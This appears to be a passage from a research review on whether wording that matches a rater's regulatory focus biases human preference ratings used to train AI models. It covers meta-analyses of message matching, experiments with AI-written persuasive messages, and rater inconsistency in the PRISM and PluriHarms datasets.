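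Ines and Karl differ in chronic focus, whereas most experimenters induce a situational one. The average effect on evaluations was almost the same whether researchers measured chronic focus (.22) or induced a focus (.23). However, only 16 of the 137 effects involved chronic focus. Studies that measured it with the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, the most common instrument, averaged .15, while studies that used other measures averaged .26.

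Involvement, meaning whether people had a reason to think hard about their judgment, made a much larger difference. The average effect of fit on evaluations was .24 when involvement was low and .08 when it was high, and the average effect on intentions was .22 and .03. Grewal and colleagues describe an experiment by Jing Wang and Angela Lee that fits this pattern. Participants who believed that a product was aimed at people like them and would soon go on sale locally attended to all the relevant information, and fit did not affect their judgments. Fit did affect the judgments of participants who believed that the product was still in development and that the company only wanted preliminary feedback.

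It is unclear which group raters resemble. They are paid to be attentive, but they usually judge answers to other people's questions, one after another, and will never act on the advice. A user who asks about their own savings and then clicks thumbs-up has more at stake, so this pattern suggests that framing fit might affect users' clicks less than raters' comparisons. This evidence is too weak to rely on. Only 18 effects on evaluations came from high-involvement studies, which may have differed from the rest in other ways, and involvement did not change the effect of fit on behaviour. In addition, one of the largest effects in the mug experiments appeared when students were spending their own money.

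Grewal and colleagues also looked at whether fit makes every reaction more favourable or intensifies whatever reaction a person already has. They distinguished fit with how a person pursues a goal from fit with the consequences a message emphasizes. In unpleasant situations, the first kind made reactions more negative (r = .13, where positive values indicate intensification) and the second made them more favourable (r = −.14). The two savings answers differ mainly in the consequences they emphasize, since one is about moving forward and the other is about not falling behind. If this result applies to them, Karl would score a bad answer higher when its wording suited him.

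The team added that analysis after the main ones, and their coding for the main averages already assumed the same theory. For unpleasant situations, when fit came from how a person pursued a goal, they counted a more negative reaction as evidence of fit, but when it came from the consequences, they counted a more positive one. Results in opposite directions could therefore both raise the average. The effect on the totals is probably modest, because most experiments used pleasant situations.

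### Matching messages to motives

Regulatory fit is one form of message matching, the wider practice of adapting a message to its audience. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, in which researchers matched messages to people's motives. These motives included regulatory focus, cultural and political values, and the wish to make a good impression. The search for experiments ended in December 2018.

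The average effect was r = .20, with a 95% confidence interval from .18 to .22. It varied with how researchers knew what motivated their participants:

| How researchers established the motive | Average r |
|---|---|
| Induced it, or used one tied to the product or situation | .22 |
| Measured it | .17 |
| Inferred it from group membership, such as nationality | .14 |

The result closest to framing fit is r = .15, from experiments that matched gain or loss frames to a lasting characteristic of the person. This result is a mixture, because some of those experiments matched frames to cultural values. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues grouped their studies by features such as technique, type of comparison and sample, but not by motive, so their main results include no average for regulatory focus alone. Someone could calculate that average from their public list of studies, which records the motive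 used in each one.

The effect may be larger for induced motives because an induced focus is still active when people read the message, whereas a questionnaire measures only how they usually think. If the difference is real, the focus induced by rating instructions could matter more than lasting differences between raters. But the experiments compared also differed in other ways, and Grewal and colleagues found no such advantage for evaluations. An induction that lasts through a ten-minute laboratory session may also wear off during a day of rating.

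Effects vary widely around the average. For motivational matching, the 95% prediction interval runs from −.38 to .66. This is the range where the effect in a new experiment would probably fall, whereas a confidence interval covers only the average. Under the statistical model behind the prediction interval, about a quarter of effects would be below zero, meaning the matched message would do worse than the alternative.

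The 702 experiments differed in topic, motive, audience and wording, and some of those differences presumably explain why matching worked in some and failed in others. But nobody can yet predict the effect for a particular kind of message with much confidence. In AI ratings, $\varphi$ might therefore be positive for questions about savings, zero for questions about grammar and negative for questions about grief, and a study confined to one topic could give a misleading answer about the others.

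The systematic review *Does regulatory fit lead to more effective health communication?* (2015) reports more favourable results. Most of its 30 studies found that fit made health messages more effective. The review is a narrative synthesis, which describes the findings without averaging them, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Twenty-one of the studies measured what people intended to do, and 19 used university students.

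### The benefit of a match and the cost of a mismatch

When a matched message beats a mismatched one, the match may have helped, the mismatch may have hurt, or both. In the 2022 meta-analysis, matched messages had an advantage of r = .30 over messages that conflicted with the reader's motives, .19 over messages that neither suited nor opposed those motives, and .17 over a generic message that everyone received.

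These averages come from different experiments, so Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated the effects of matched and mismatched messages in two studies of American adults. In the first, with 689 people, messages encouraging volunteering were substantially less successful the more elements they contained that conflicted with a person's reasons for volunteering. The second, with 1,101 people, used appeals to liberal or conservative values, and the harm from a politically mismatched message was larger than the benefit from a matched one.

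Neither study involved regulatory focus, and a political mismatch is probably much more irritating than the wrong kind of encouragement. A liberal may read a conservative appeal as coming from the other side, whereas Karl has no reason to feel attacked by "keep you moving forward". Still, the distinction affects what a developer could do. If framing fit comes mainly from raters disliking a mismatch, plain wording that leans neither way would avoid most of the bias. If it comes mainly from raters liking a match, a plain answer would lose to a matched one. A frame-swapped pair cannot distinguish these cases because it always compares a matched answer with a mismatched one, but adding a third answer with neutral wording would.

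### Opinions of a proposal and ratings of a text

For AI training, the most important limitation of the 2022 meta-analysis is that it explicitly excluded people's evaluations of the messages themselves, which are what raters provide. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues counted intentions, behaviour, and attitudes towards whatever a message promoted. The average of .20 therefore applies to Karl's opinion of saving £250 a month, not to his opinion of the answer that recommends it.

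The effect on ratings could be larger, since the text is the most obvious explanation for a feeling that arises while the rater is reading it. It could also be smaller. The early message studies suggest this, because their results for perceived persuasiveness were less consistent.

The meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which the same person saw more than one version of a message, so its participants never faced a rater's usual task of choosing between two texts. The 2010 paper on regulatory fit counted reactions to messages only as part of its broad evaluation category. Together, the two reviews show that experiments on fit usually find a positive effect, but extending that effect to side-by-side judgments of two answers is still an inference.

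### How much wording usually matters

An average of .2 is high for research on persuasive messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies. Each meta-analysis was about one choice a writer might make, such as whether to use humour, tell a story or ask rhetorical questions. The median effect was about r = .10, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included zero, so the option that was better on average could easily be worse in the next study.

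Across 165 comparisons with 50,780 participants, gain and loss framing differed very little in persuasiveness on average (r = .016). This is evidence against a strong general preference for one frame (the term $a$ in the framing-fit formula), at least for persuasion. It is compatible with framing fit, because opposite effects on the two kinds of reader can cancel out in an average.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at results under particular conditions, such as one type of audience or topic. This tested a version of an argument that supporters of message matching would make, that the average effect will be small when writers ignore the audience. Of the 30 choices, 15 had enough studies for the analysis. Even under the most favourable condition for each, the median effect rose only to .13, and 13 of the 15 prediction intervals still included zero. The analysis did not test regulatory fit, but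 it is a reason for caution about any claim that the right condition will make a weak effect of wording strong and dependable.

They also found that replacing weak arguments with strong ones had an average effect of .19, about the same as matching a message to its reader's motives. This similarity seems more likely to come from something about the studies than from motives mattering as much as the quality of an argument. The estimate for argument strength comes from only 13 studies and is imprecise, and the estimate for matching may be too high.

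### Publication bias and the quality of the studies

Journals tend to prefer significant results. If researchers leave their null results unpublished, an average of the published studies will overstate the effect. To check for this, Grewal and colleagues calculated that it would take 29,679 unpublished studies with no effect to make their result for evaluations barely significant. They took this as a sign that publication bias was unlikely to explain the result.

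That enormous number only bears on whether the effect exists, not on whether its true size is .24 or .12. The method also assumes that the missing results average zero, though some could be negative, and it cannot detect selective reporting of analyses.

Small samples could inflate an average if only significant results were included. The effects on evaluation came from about 82 people each, and a study of that size needs a correlation of about .22 to reach significance. If the true correlation were .15, only about 27% of such studies would reach significance, and the average of those alone would be above .22. The actual set of results is not filtered so completely, because Grewal and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished work and entered a result as zero when an article reported only that it was not significant.

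Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues checked more thoroughly for publication bias. About a fifth of their effects came from dissertations, where null results are more likely to be reported, and these did not differ reliably from the effects in journals. They also plotted effects against their precision. The plots were not lopsided, as they should have been if small studies with disappointing results were missing. The team concluded that publication bias had probably not changed their main findings by much.

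The plots for interaction effects were more worrying because a large share of these effects fell just inside the conventional limit for significance. This suggests that selective analysis or publication had inflated the number of significant results. A likely reason, according to Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, is that the hypothesis in an experiment with two messages and two kinds of reader usually depends on the interaction, so researchers have more incentive to make that result significant than any other. Framing fit is an interaction too, so the suspicious results are the ones most relevant to it. The averages are somewhat reassuring, since simple comparisons of a matched message with another message gave .21 for attitudes, not far below the .24 from interactions.

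The supplement to the meta-analysis also reports an average effect of .09 for studies that clearly described randomly assigning participants to messages, compared with .21 for studies whose descriptions were unclear. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found most of this difference in intentions. For attitudes, which are closer to ratings, the average effect was nearly the same in both groups. The clearly randomized studies were also almost three times as large on average and may have addressed harder problems, so better randomization may not explain their smaller effects.

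A second comparison in the supplement is closer to framing fit. The average interaction effect on attitudes was .16 in studies where participants' or researchers' knowledge of the conditions was unlikely to have influenced the result, and .28 in studies whose reports left this unclear. Together, the checks make it unlikely that the whole effect is an artefact, but .15 looks like a safer estimate than .20 or .24 for a reader whose focus is measured.

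### A failed replication outside persuasion

Preregistered replications, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, address selective reporting more directly. *Revisiting regulatory fit and its effect on honesty* (Ścigała, Schild and Pfattheicher, 2025), the largest recent attempt in this field, reports three preregistered studies with 3,150 participants. It follows up a 2022 report by Achar and Lee that fit strengthens people's existing moral tendencies, so that honest people behave more honestly and dishonest people less so.

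Aarhus University's *Does "feeling right" make us act right?* reports three studies, none of which supported the original finding. The researchers used questionnaires to measure people's honesty and readiness to excuse their own wrongdoing, then gave them tasks with real rewards for cheating and asked what they intended to do when reporting tax. People's behaviour matched their character whether or not they experienced fit.

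This null result bears only indirectly on persuasion. The participants were not judging a message, and a decision to cheat involves self-interest, habit and fear of being caught, any of which could outweigh a faint sense of correctness. Unlike framing fit, the hypothesis also required fit to push honest and dishonest people in opposite directions, so a simple benefit from fit could exist without appearing in these studies.

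The result mainly counts against the claim that fit intensifies whatever reaction a person already has. It comes from one domain, with far more participants than the early experiments used. Ścigała and colleagues suggest that the effect may not be robust, or that their method of producing fit may not have worked reliably. An unreliable method would also cast doubt on much persuasion research, since many of its experiments depend on similar short tasks. Studies that measure chronic focus and vary only the wording of a message would be less affected.

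Results from other areas are mixed. *A regulatory focus perspective on performance goals' effects on achievement* (Świątkowski and Dompnier, 2020) combined six studies of achievement and found an effect of fit, though with only 749 participants in total.

*How do we optimize message matching interventions?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2020) tested persuasive messages in an online experiment with 568 people, several times as many as in the early message studies. It found an advantage for messages matched to two characteristics at once, promotion focus and a tendency to define oneself through relationships. Because the advantage came from the combination, the result does not show how much promotion focus contributes alone.

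The most informative replication for framing fit would repeat the early experiment that measured 86 students' chronic focus and gave them an eager or vigilant message. If the true correlation is .15, a study of 86 people has a 28% chance of finding a significant effect. A preregistered replication would need about 460 people to have a 90% chance. Participants should rate the message as well as the proposal.

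### From a correlation to a choice

If the correlation between a rater's focus and choice is r = .20, 60% of raters like Ines and 40% of those like Karl would pick the eager answer. This assumes that half the raters resemble Ines and half resemble Karl, that the two answers are equally good, and that neither wording is more popular overall. Under these assumptions, the correlation equals the difference between the proportions of the two groups that pick the eager answer.

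| Estimate applied to raters | r | Ines picks the eager answer | Karl picks the eager answer | Implied $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fit, all evaluations | .24 | 62% | 38% | 0.49 |
| Matching to any motive | .20 | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| Frames matched to a lasting characteristic | .15 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.30 |
| Regulatory fit, high involvement | .08 | 54% | 46% | 0.16 |

The conversion is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because almost all the underlying experiments showed each person one message. Framing fit could have a larger effect in a direct comparison. Some raters give high scores to everything and others give low ones, which adds noise when each person sees a single message but cancels out when one person compares two. This advantage would shrink if raters noticed the difference in wording and discounted it.

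Real pairs of answers also tend to differ in quality, so framing fit decides the outcome less often. Under the estimate of 0.30, if the vigilant answer were better by one point on the reward model's scale, Ines would pick the eager answer 33% of the time and Karl 21%. If it were better by two points, the figures would be 15% and 9%.

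## Experiments with messages written by AI

The closest thing so far to a direct test of framing fit is a small experiment on adverts for exercise, which Sandra Matz of Columbia University and colleagues published in 2024. It was one of several studies of whether ChatGPT could tailor persuasive messages to people's personalities and motives. ChatGPT wrote one advert for promotion-focused readers and another for prevention-focused readers, and 192 people said which was more effective. They leaned slightly towards the advert that suited their own focus, but the effect was not statistically significant.

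### Two adverts for exercise

The researchers gave ChatGPT few instructions. For the prevention version, they asked only for a short advert that would persuade a prevention-focused person to exercise more. Participants saw both adverts and marked their preference on 11-point scales with one advert at each end. They then filled in a questionnaire with seven statements about promotion, such as often imagining how they would achieve their hopes, and seven about prevention, such as concentrating on avoiding bad events. The researchers subtracted each person's prevention score from their promotion score, which gives a number much like $f_i$ in the framing-fit formula.

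A two-ended scale works much like the form a rater fills in. People use both to judge one text relative to another, as they did with Anthropic's eight-point scale.

Developers usually record only which response a person preferred, whereas Matz and colleagues also recorded how strongly. Suppose that people's promotion focus and their preference for the promotion advert both follow a bell curve, that the two have a correlation of .12, and that the two adverts are equally popular overall. A developer who recorded only the winner would find that 54% of the more promotion-focused half picked the promotion advert, compared with 46% of the other half.

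The experiment's estimate was β = 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.27. β is how many standard deviations people's preference shifted for each standard deviation of difference in their focus, after adjusting for age, gender and other background characteristics, and it behaves much like a correlation. The result is consistent with both no effect and an effect of the usual size, since the interval includes zero as well as 0.15 and 0.24, two of the averages from experiments with human-written messages.

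A sample of 192 was too small to settle the question. The standard error of a correlation in such a sample is about $1/\sqrt{189}$, or 0.073, so an observed correlation has to reach about .14 to be significant. An experiment this size would produce a significant result about 38% of the time if the true correlation were .12, about 55% if it were .15, and about 80% if it were .20. The lack of significance is therefore some evidence against a large effect but hardly any against a small one.

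The two adverts also differed in more than framing. ChatGPT was free to choose different arguments for each audience, and an advert about having more energy gives different reasons to exercise from one about avoiding heart disease. A participant could prefer either advert because its reasons were better. The experiment used only one pair of adverts, on one topic. *Promoting physical activity*, a 2025 paper on regulatory fit, points out that few studies have tested fit in exercise, so there is little to compare the result with.

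### Personality, moral values and willingness to pay

Matz and colleagues had more success with other characteristics. They tested adverts for iPhones and Nike trainers written for people high or low in particular personality traits, and political speeches about climate change written to appeal to particular moral values.

| Characteristic | Subject of the message | People | β | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
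| Extraversion | iPhone | 471 | .29 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | iPhone | 471 | .20 | Yes |
| Openness | iPhone | 471 | .16 | Yes |
| Agreeableness | iPhone | 471 | .00 | No |
| Extraversion | Trainers | 192 | .19 | Yes |
| Openness | Trainers | 192 | .19 | Yes |
| Fairness | Climate change | 192 | .25 | Yes |
| Loyalty | Climate change | 192 | .17 | Yes |
| Regulatory focus | Exercise | 192 | .12 | No |

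Regulatory focus is near the bottom of the table, but its interval overlaps most of the others, so the table does not show that people respond less to messages matched to their regulatory focus than to messages matched to their extraversion. The iPhone results also show that estimates from small samples can be unreliable. An earlier test of the same adverts with 120 people gave estimates of .40 for extraversion and .36 for openness.

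The larger iPhone experiment tested whether matching adverts to readers' personalities has less effect when readers know about it. One group received no explanation, another learned that an AI had written the adverts, and a third learned that the AI had tailored them to different personalities. The effect of matching did not differ significantly between the groups. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reached a similar conclusion about pop-up warnings on political adverts, in three studies with more than 1,700 participants in total.

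These results seem to conflict with the idea that people mistake feeling right for a reaction to the message. In the early laboratory work, the effect of fit on opinions disappeared when researchers pointed out where the feeling came from. But telling readers that an advert is tailored tells them nothing about their feelings, and personality matching may not work through feeling right. A reader who likes parties may prefer an advert about parties simply because they like parties. At most, the warning studies suggest that telling Karl about eager and vigilant wording might not stop him from preferring the vigilant answer.

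A later experiment in the same paper compared ratings with willingness to pay. Each of 320 people saw only one iPhone advert and one climate speech, so nobody could compare a matching message with a mismatched one. Matching still raised ratings of effectiveness (β = 0.25 for the advert and 0.23 for the speech), but it had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay for the phone (β = 0.04) or donate to the politician (β = 0.08).

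The intervals for ratings and money overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that matching affects one more than the other. Matching did affect money elsewhere in the paper, where people who read a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more than those who read a generic one. Across their studies, though, Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on ratings than on willingness to pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in conversations about giving to charity, where changes in a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently alter their donations. This pattern is unhelpful for AI training because developers collect ratings, and wording that raises a rating may not affect what users do afterwards.

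### Holding the content constant

GPT-3 wrote the iPhone adverts and a February 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote the ones about exercise, so all of these results come from models that are now very old. Newer models follow instructions far better, but using them won't necessarily make a better test, because a model told to write for a certain kind of person may still change the argument along with the tone.

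Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, ran into this problem with GPT-4. They asked 189 people in China to compare messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination on the same kind of 11-point scale. Only one of four combinations of topic and personality trait showed a matching effect. Rereading the messages, they saw that the smartwatch advert for less open people described health monitoring and mobile payment, while the one for more open people described the watch as an extension of the wearer's individuality and gave much less detail about what it did.

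For their next study, with 219 new participants, they told GPT-4 to cover the same main features in both versions. Matching effects then appeared in nearly every comparison, mostly with standardised differences between 0.32 and 0.45, equivalent to correlations of about .16 to .22. A third study, with 210 people, used six more pairs of messages on subjects from music festivals to bottled water, and found significant effects in 16 of 18 tests. The tests were not fully independent, because each pair was used in three of them, on persuasiveness, attitude and intention.

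This is encouraging for testing framing fit, because a frame-swapped pair is a stricter version of the same idea. It also gives a reason why the exercise experiment might have missed an effect. But the first two studies can't be compared cleanly, because they used different people and texts, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to the fixed-content version. They also did not measure regulatory focus.

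Xu and colleagues also found that readers in general preferred outgoing wording for a music festival and warm wording for disaster relief, whatever their own personality. They suggest that wording can feel right for a topic, and cite regulatory fit as one possible reason. The experiments therefore found both a shared preference for wording that fits the subject, like the term $a$ in the framing-fit formula, and a preference that varies with the reader, like $\varphi$.

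### Larger studies and newer models

The biggest experiments since then have found that personalisation adds little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In some conversations the model knew the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The researchers also trained some models on personal data and used a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply for a particular person.

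On average, these personalisation methods moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and none added more than one point. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points without personalisation. Moral reframing, or recasting an argument in terms of the audience's values, did worse than the plain instruction. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, so personalisation added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims.

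This result is evidence against the view that fitting a message to a person is a powerful way to change minds. It is weaker evidence about ratings, because the participants reported opinions on political issues and did not rate the model's writing. The personal information covered their views and demographics, not their regulatory focus. An opinion on immigration is also harder to shift than a choice between two savings answers with the same content.

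*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. Much of that advantage could come from choosing different arguments for different people, which would not be a framing effect. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports a political experiment in which neither customised messages nor conversations did better than a single basic argument.

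An experiment on charity appeals is closer to what raters do. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of them and people wrote the rest. Some posts matched the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a very different person. Participants rated how persuasive each post was and could give away part of a 10-cent bonus.

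In the second of two studies, with 642 people, the AI's matched posts scored 4.93 out of 7, about the same as its generic posts, at 4.94. Posts meant for someone else scored 4.55, about 0.4 of a point lower. The first study, with 658 people, found the same pattern in the ratings. Matched posts raised more in donations than generic ones only in the second study.

If framing fit works in the same way, Karl would mark down an eager answer but would not prefer a vigilant answer to a neutral one. The comparison is loose, because a political or religious mismatch probably puts readers off more than a framing mismatch. When people wrote the posts, Caffier and colleagues found no significant differences in persuasiveness ratings between matched, generic and mismatched posts, so the penalty may depend on how heavily GPT-4.5 tailored its posts.

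El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran AI-written adverts on Meta's platforms for men, women, young adults and older adults in Britain. Here too, tailored adverts did not get significantly more engagement overall than an advert written for everyone, and one kind of tailoring reduced engagement among older adults. Meta's software chose which users saw each advert, so engagement depended on those choices as well as on the text.

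The team also asked 800 people from the same groups to pick their favourite of four adverts. About 42% of men and of women chose the untailored one, compared with the 25% at most that it would have received from an even split. Yet that advert had no significant advantage on the platform.

Reviewers disagree about how well personalisation works. Jacob Teeny and Matz, who both worked on the 2024 experiments, reviewed the field in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that personalised messages generally beat generic ones in the studies they covered. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which now covers research up to October 2025, describes the results for political microtargeting as mixed. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) are the most sceptical, having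 combined 41 studies in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* and found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. Matching has worked fairly well when people compare or rate texts, less consistently when researchers measure opinions, and poorly when they measure behaviour. The results for ratings are the most relevant to AI training, but even there Caffier and colleagues found no benefit over a good generic message. Little of this work since 2024 has examined regulatory focus, so the large null results mostly concern demographics, personality and politics.

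### Regulatory focus and chatbots

Studies of regulatory focus in chatbot users have usually examined how people react to the chatbot itself. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* (Zhang and Abdullah, 2026) reports three experiments with 832 people that varied how humanlike a shopping chatbot seemed. Promotion focus strengthened the tendency to feel close to a humanlike chatbot and trust it. Prevention focus made people more alert to inconsistencies in its behaviour. The experiments did not match the wording of the chatbot's advice to the user's focus.

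*Chatbot Advertising As a Double-Edged Sword* reports two experiments on highly personalised adverts from chatbots. Promotion-focused consumers liked the adverts more because they thought about the benefits of sharing their data, while prevention-focused consumers thought about the risks and liked the adverts less. The effect of the message therefore depended on the person's focus, but the experiments varied the use of personal data rather than the framing of the same advice.

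Effects like these could still appear in preference data. If Ines trusts chatbots more than Karl does, she may click thumbs-up more often on anything an assistant writes, though this would mostly cancel out when she compares two AI responses.

At least one experiment varied the wording of advice, giving about 260 people promotion-focused or prevention-focused advice from a human, a plain AI or a humanlike AI before they made a final decision. The wording had no clear effect on how much faster the final decision was than the initial one (p = .062), and this did not depend on the type of adviser. Response times are a poor measure of whether people thought the advice was good, and the analysis did not consider whether participants themselves were promotion-focused or prevention-focused.

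These experiments do not measure raters' regulatory focus and also ask them which of two versions of the same answer is better. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) covers part of this design. Experts compared advice from language models with popular advice from Reddit, and 148 undergraduates described what they wanted from an AI adviser. The students wanted goal-focused structure from a coach-like adviser, and warmth and humour from a friend-like one. The adviser's role might also affect how much vigilance or eagerness sounds natural, but the survey did not test framing.

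### Judging an advert and judging an answer

Matz and colleagues asked people which advert was more effective. An advert is meant to persuade its reader, so if Karl says the prevention advert is more effective, he may be correctly reporting that he finds it more persuasive. By contrast, a rater who judges the vigilant savings answer more accurate because of its wording has made a mistake. Even a strong result from the exercise adverts would therefore not have shown that raters misjudge quality.

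Asking raters to check facts might reduce the effect, because it gives them something to judge besides style. Regulatory fit has also had less influence on people with a reason to think hard. But both savings answers would pass a fact check, so the check would not help Ines choose between them.

Readers also know that an advert is trying to sell them something and may resist it, whereas someone who asks an assistant for help wants an answer. In a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) found that participants often followed GPT-4o's advice after a short conversation, though their well-being did not improve. Suitable wording could influence a user more than the reader of an advert, because the user may resist less. It could also have less influence, because someone who needs the information may care very little how it is worded.

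Most paid raters, however, did not ask the question and will not act on the answer. They have to guess what would help somebody else, whereas persuasion experiments usually ask people about their own reactions. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, because studies of the two groups had seemed to conflict.

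The survey by El Fraihi and colleagues shows how that guess can go wrong. Older adults said that they preferred adverts with themes such as nostalgia, but thought that people like them would prefer adverts in an older-sounding style. That style reduced engagement among older adults on Meta's platforms. If raters set their own taste aside when they judge for others, framing fit would weaken, but their assumptions about the user could influence their judgments instead. Karl, for example, might choose the eager answer because he thinks that young people like encouragement.

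Raters also judge many more texts than the participants in these experiments. Caffier and colleagues' participants rated six posts, while a rater may compare answers all day. With practice, Karl might start to notice eager and vigilant wording and ignore it, or he might get tired and rely more on his first impression. Nobody has measured which happens. If he picks the vigilant answer 54% of the time, he would choose it in about 108 of 200 frame-swapped pairs, instead of 100. Chance alone often produces a gap that large in one person's record, but it favours each side equally often, while Karl's focus would favour the same side every day.

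## What existing preference data shows about wording and raters

A small lean like Karl's would be hard to spot if his ratings also changed for no particular reason. Two public datasets give some idea of how much ratings change, because they include many ratings from each person and a profile of that person. Neither includes a measure of regulatory focus, but researchers have used them and other collections of ratings to study whether a change of wording moves ratings and whether raters differ in lasting ways. Framing fit depends on both.

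### Two datasets with identifiable raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, values and how they wanted AI to behave, then held several conversations with language models. For each opening message, they read replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model.

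PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, or about 45 per person. Participants had no guidelines about what makes a reply good, so their scores probably reflect personal taste more than trained workers' ratings do. PRISM told the models to keep to 50 words, roughly the length of each savings answer, to stop longer replies from winning on length alone.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people from Prolific to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests a user might send to an AI, so the raters never judged an answer. All 100 people rated every prompt, which makes it easy to compare raters with one another. They also completed questionnaires on their values, moral concerns, empathy and imagination.

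### When one person rates the same thing twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the paper with the 15-person survey on rewording, is mainly about the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and kept pairs of prompts whose numbers were very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, in which nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

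| Dataset | Similar pairs | Pairs differing by 15 points or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

These totals overstate how often raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply. The rest involved different replies to the same prompt, which a rater can reasonably score differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were. In one pair, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. The breakdown in the paper's appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues also considered more harmful.

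The appendix also gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 54.9%, from a pool of 43,933 pairs. Pairing each of the four replies to PRISM's 8,011 opening messages with every other reply to the same message would produce about 48,000 pairs, so this larger pool may consist mostly of replies that participants were comparing with each other. If so, most of the differences reflect participants liking one reply more than another.

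Better evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same model gave the same reply to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The search kept only cases with a large difference, so they show how far a rating can move but not how often.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, survey researchers' term for answers people give without having an opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the remaining five, four looked like carelessness and one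 like real ambivalence. These labels are the researchers' interpretations. A reply's score may also have depended on the other replies on the screen.

Constructed preferences are the category most relevant to framing fit. If Karl has no settled view about which savings answer is better, a faint sense that one feels right could determine which he picks. That feeling would influence him less if he already had a view.

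### When only the wording changes

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven PluriHarms pairs made equivalent requests in different words. Raters' two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

| Subject of the request | Average harm score for each wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
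|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the reactor, one wording included "ignoring alarms" and the other included a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like a benefit. The average fell by 15 points with the change of wording, so the change affected raters in a broadly similar way. This is the shared term $a$ in the framing-fit formula. One rater scored the first wording at 100 and the second at 0.

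The security pair is more interesting for framing fit. Its averages were almost equal, yet more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points, so their movements must have largely cancelled out. Framing fit would produce this pattern if people like Ines and people like Karl moved in opposite directions.

Random variation would produce it too. PluriHarms never repeats an identical prompt, so nobody can tell how much these raters' ratings would have changed if the wording had stayed the same. The identical exchanges in PRISM suggest that some raters' ratings would have changed a lot.

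### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also used a different measure to examine what happens when developers filter out unsteady raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the spread of each person's scores within a theme by the spread of that person's scores across a random set of prompts. A low ratio means the person scored prompts on the same theme similarly.

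The steadier half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half's. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing the less steady half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

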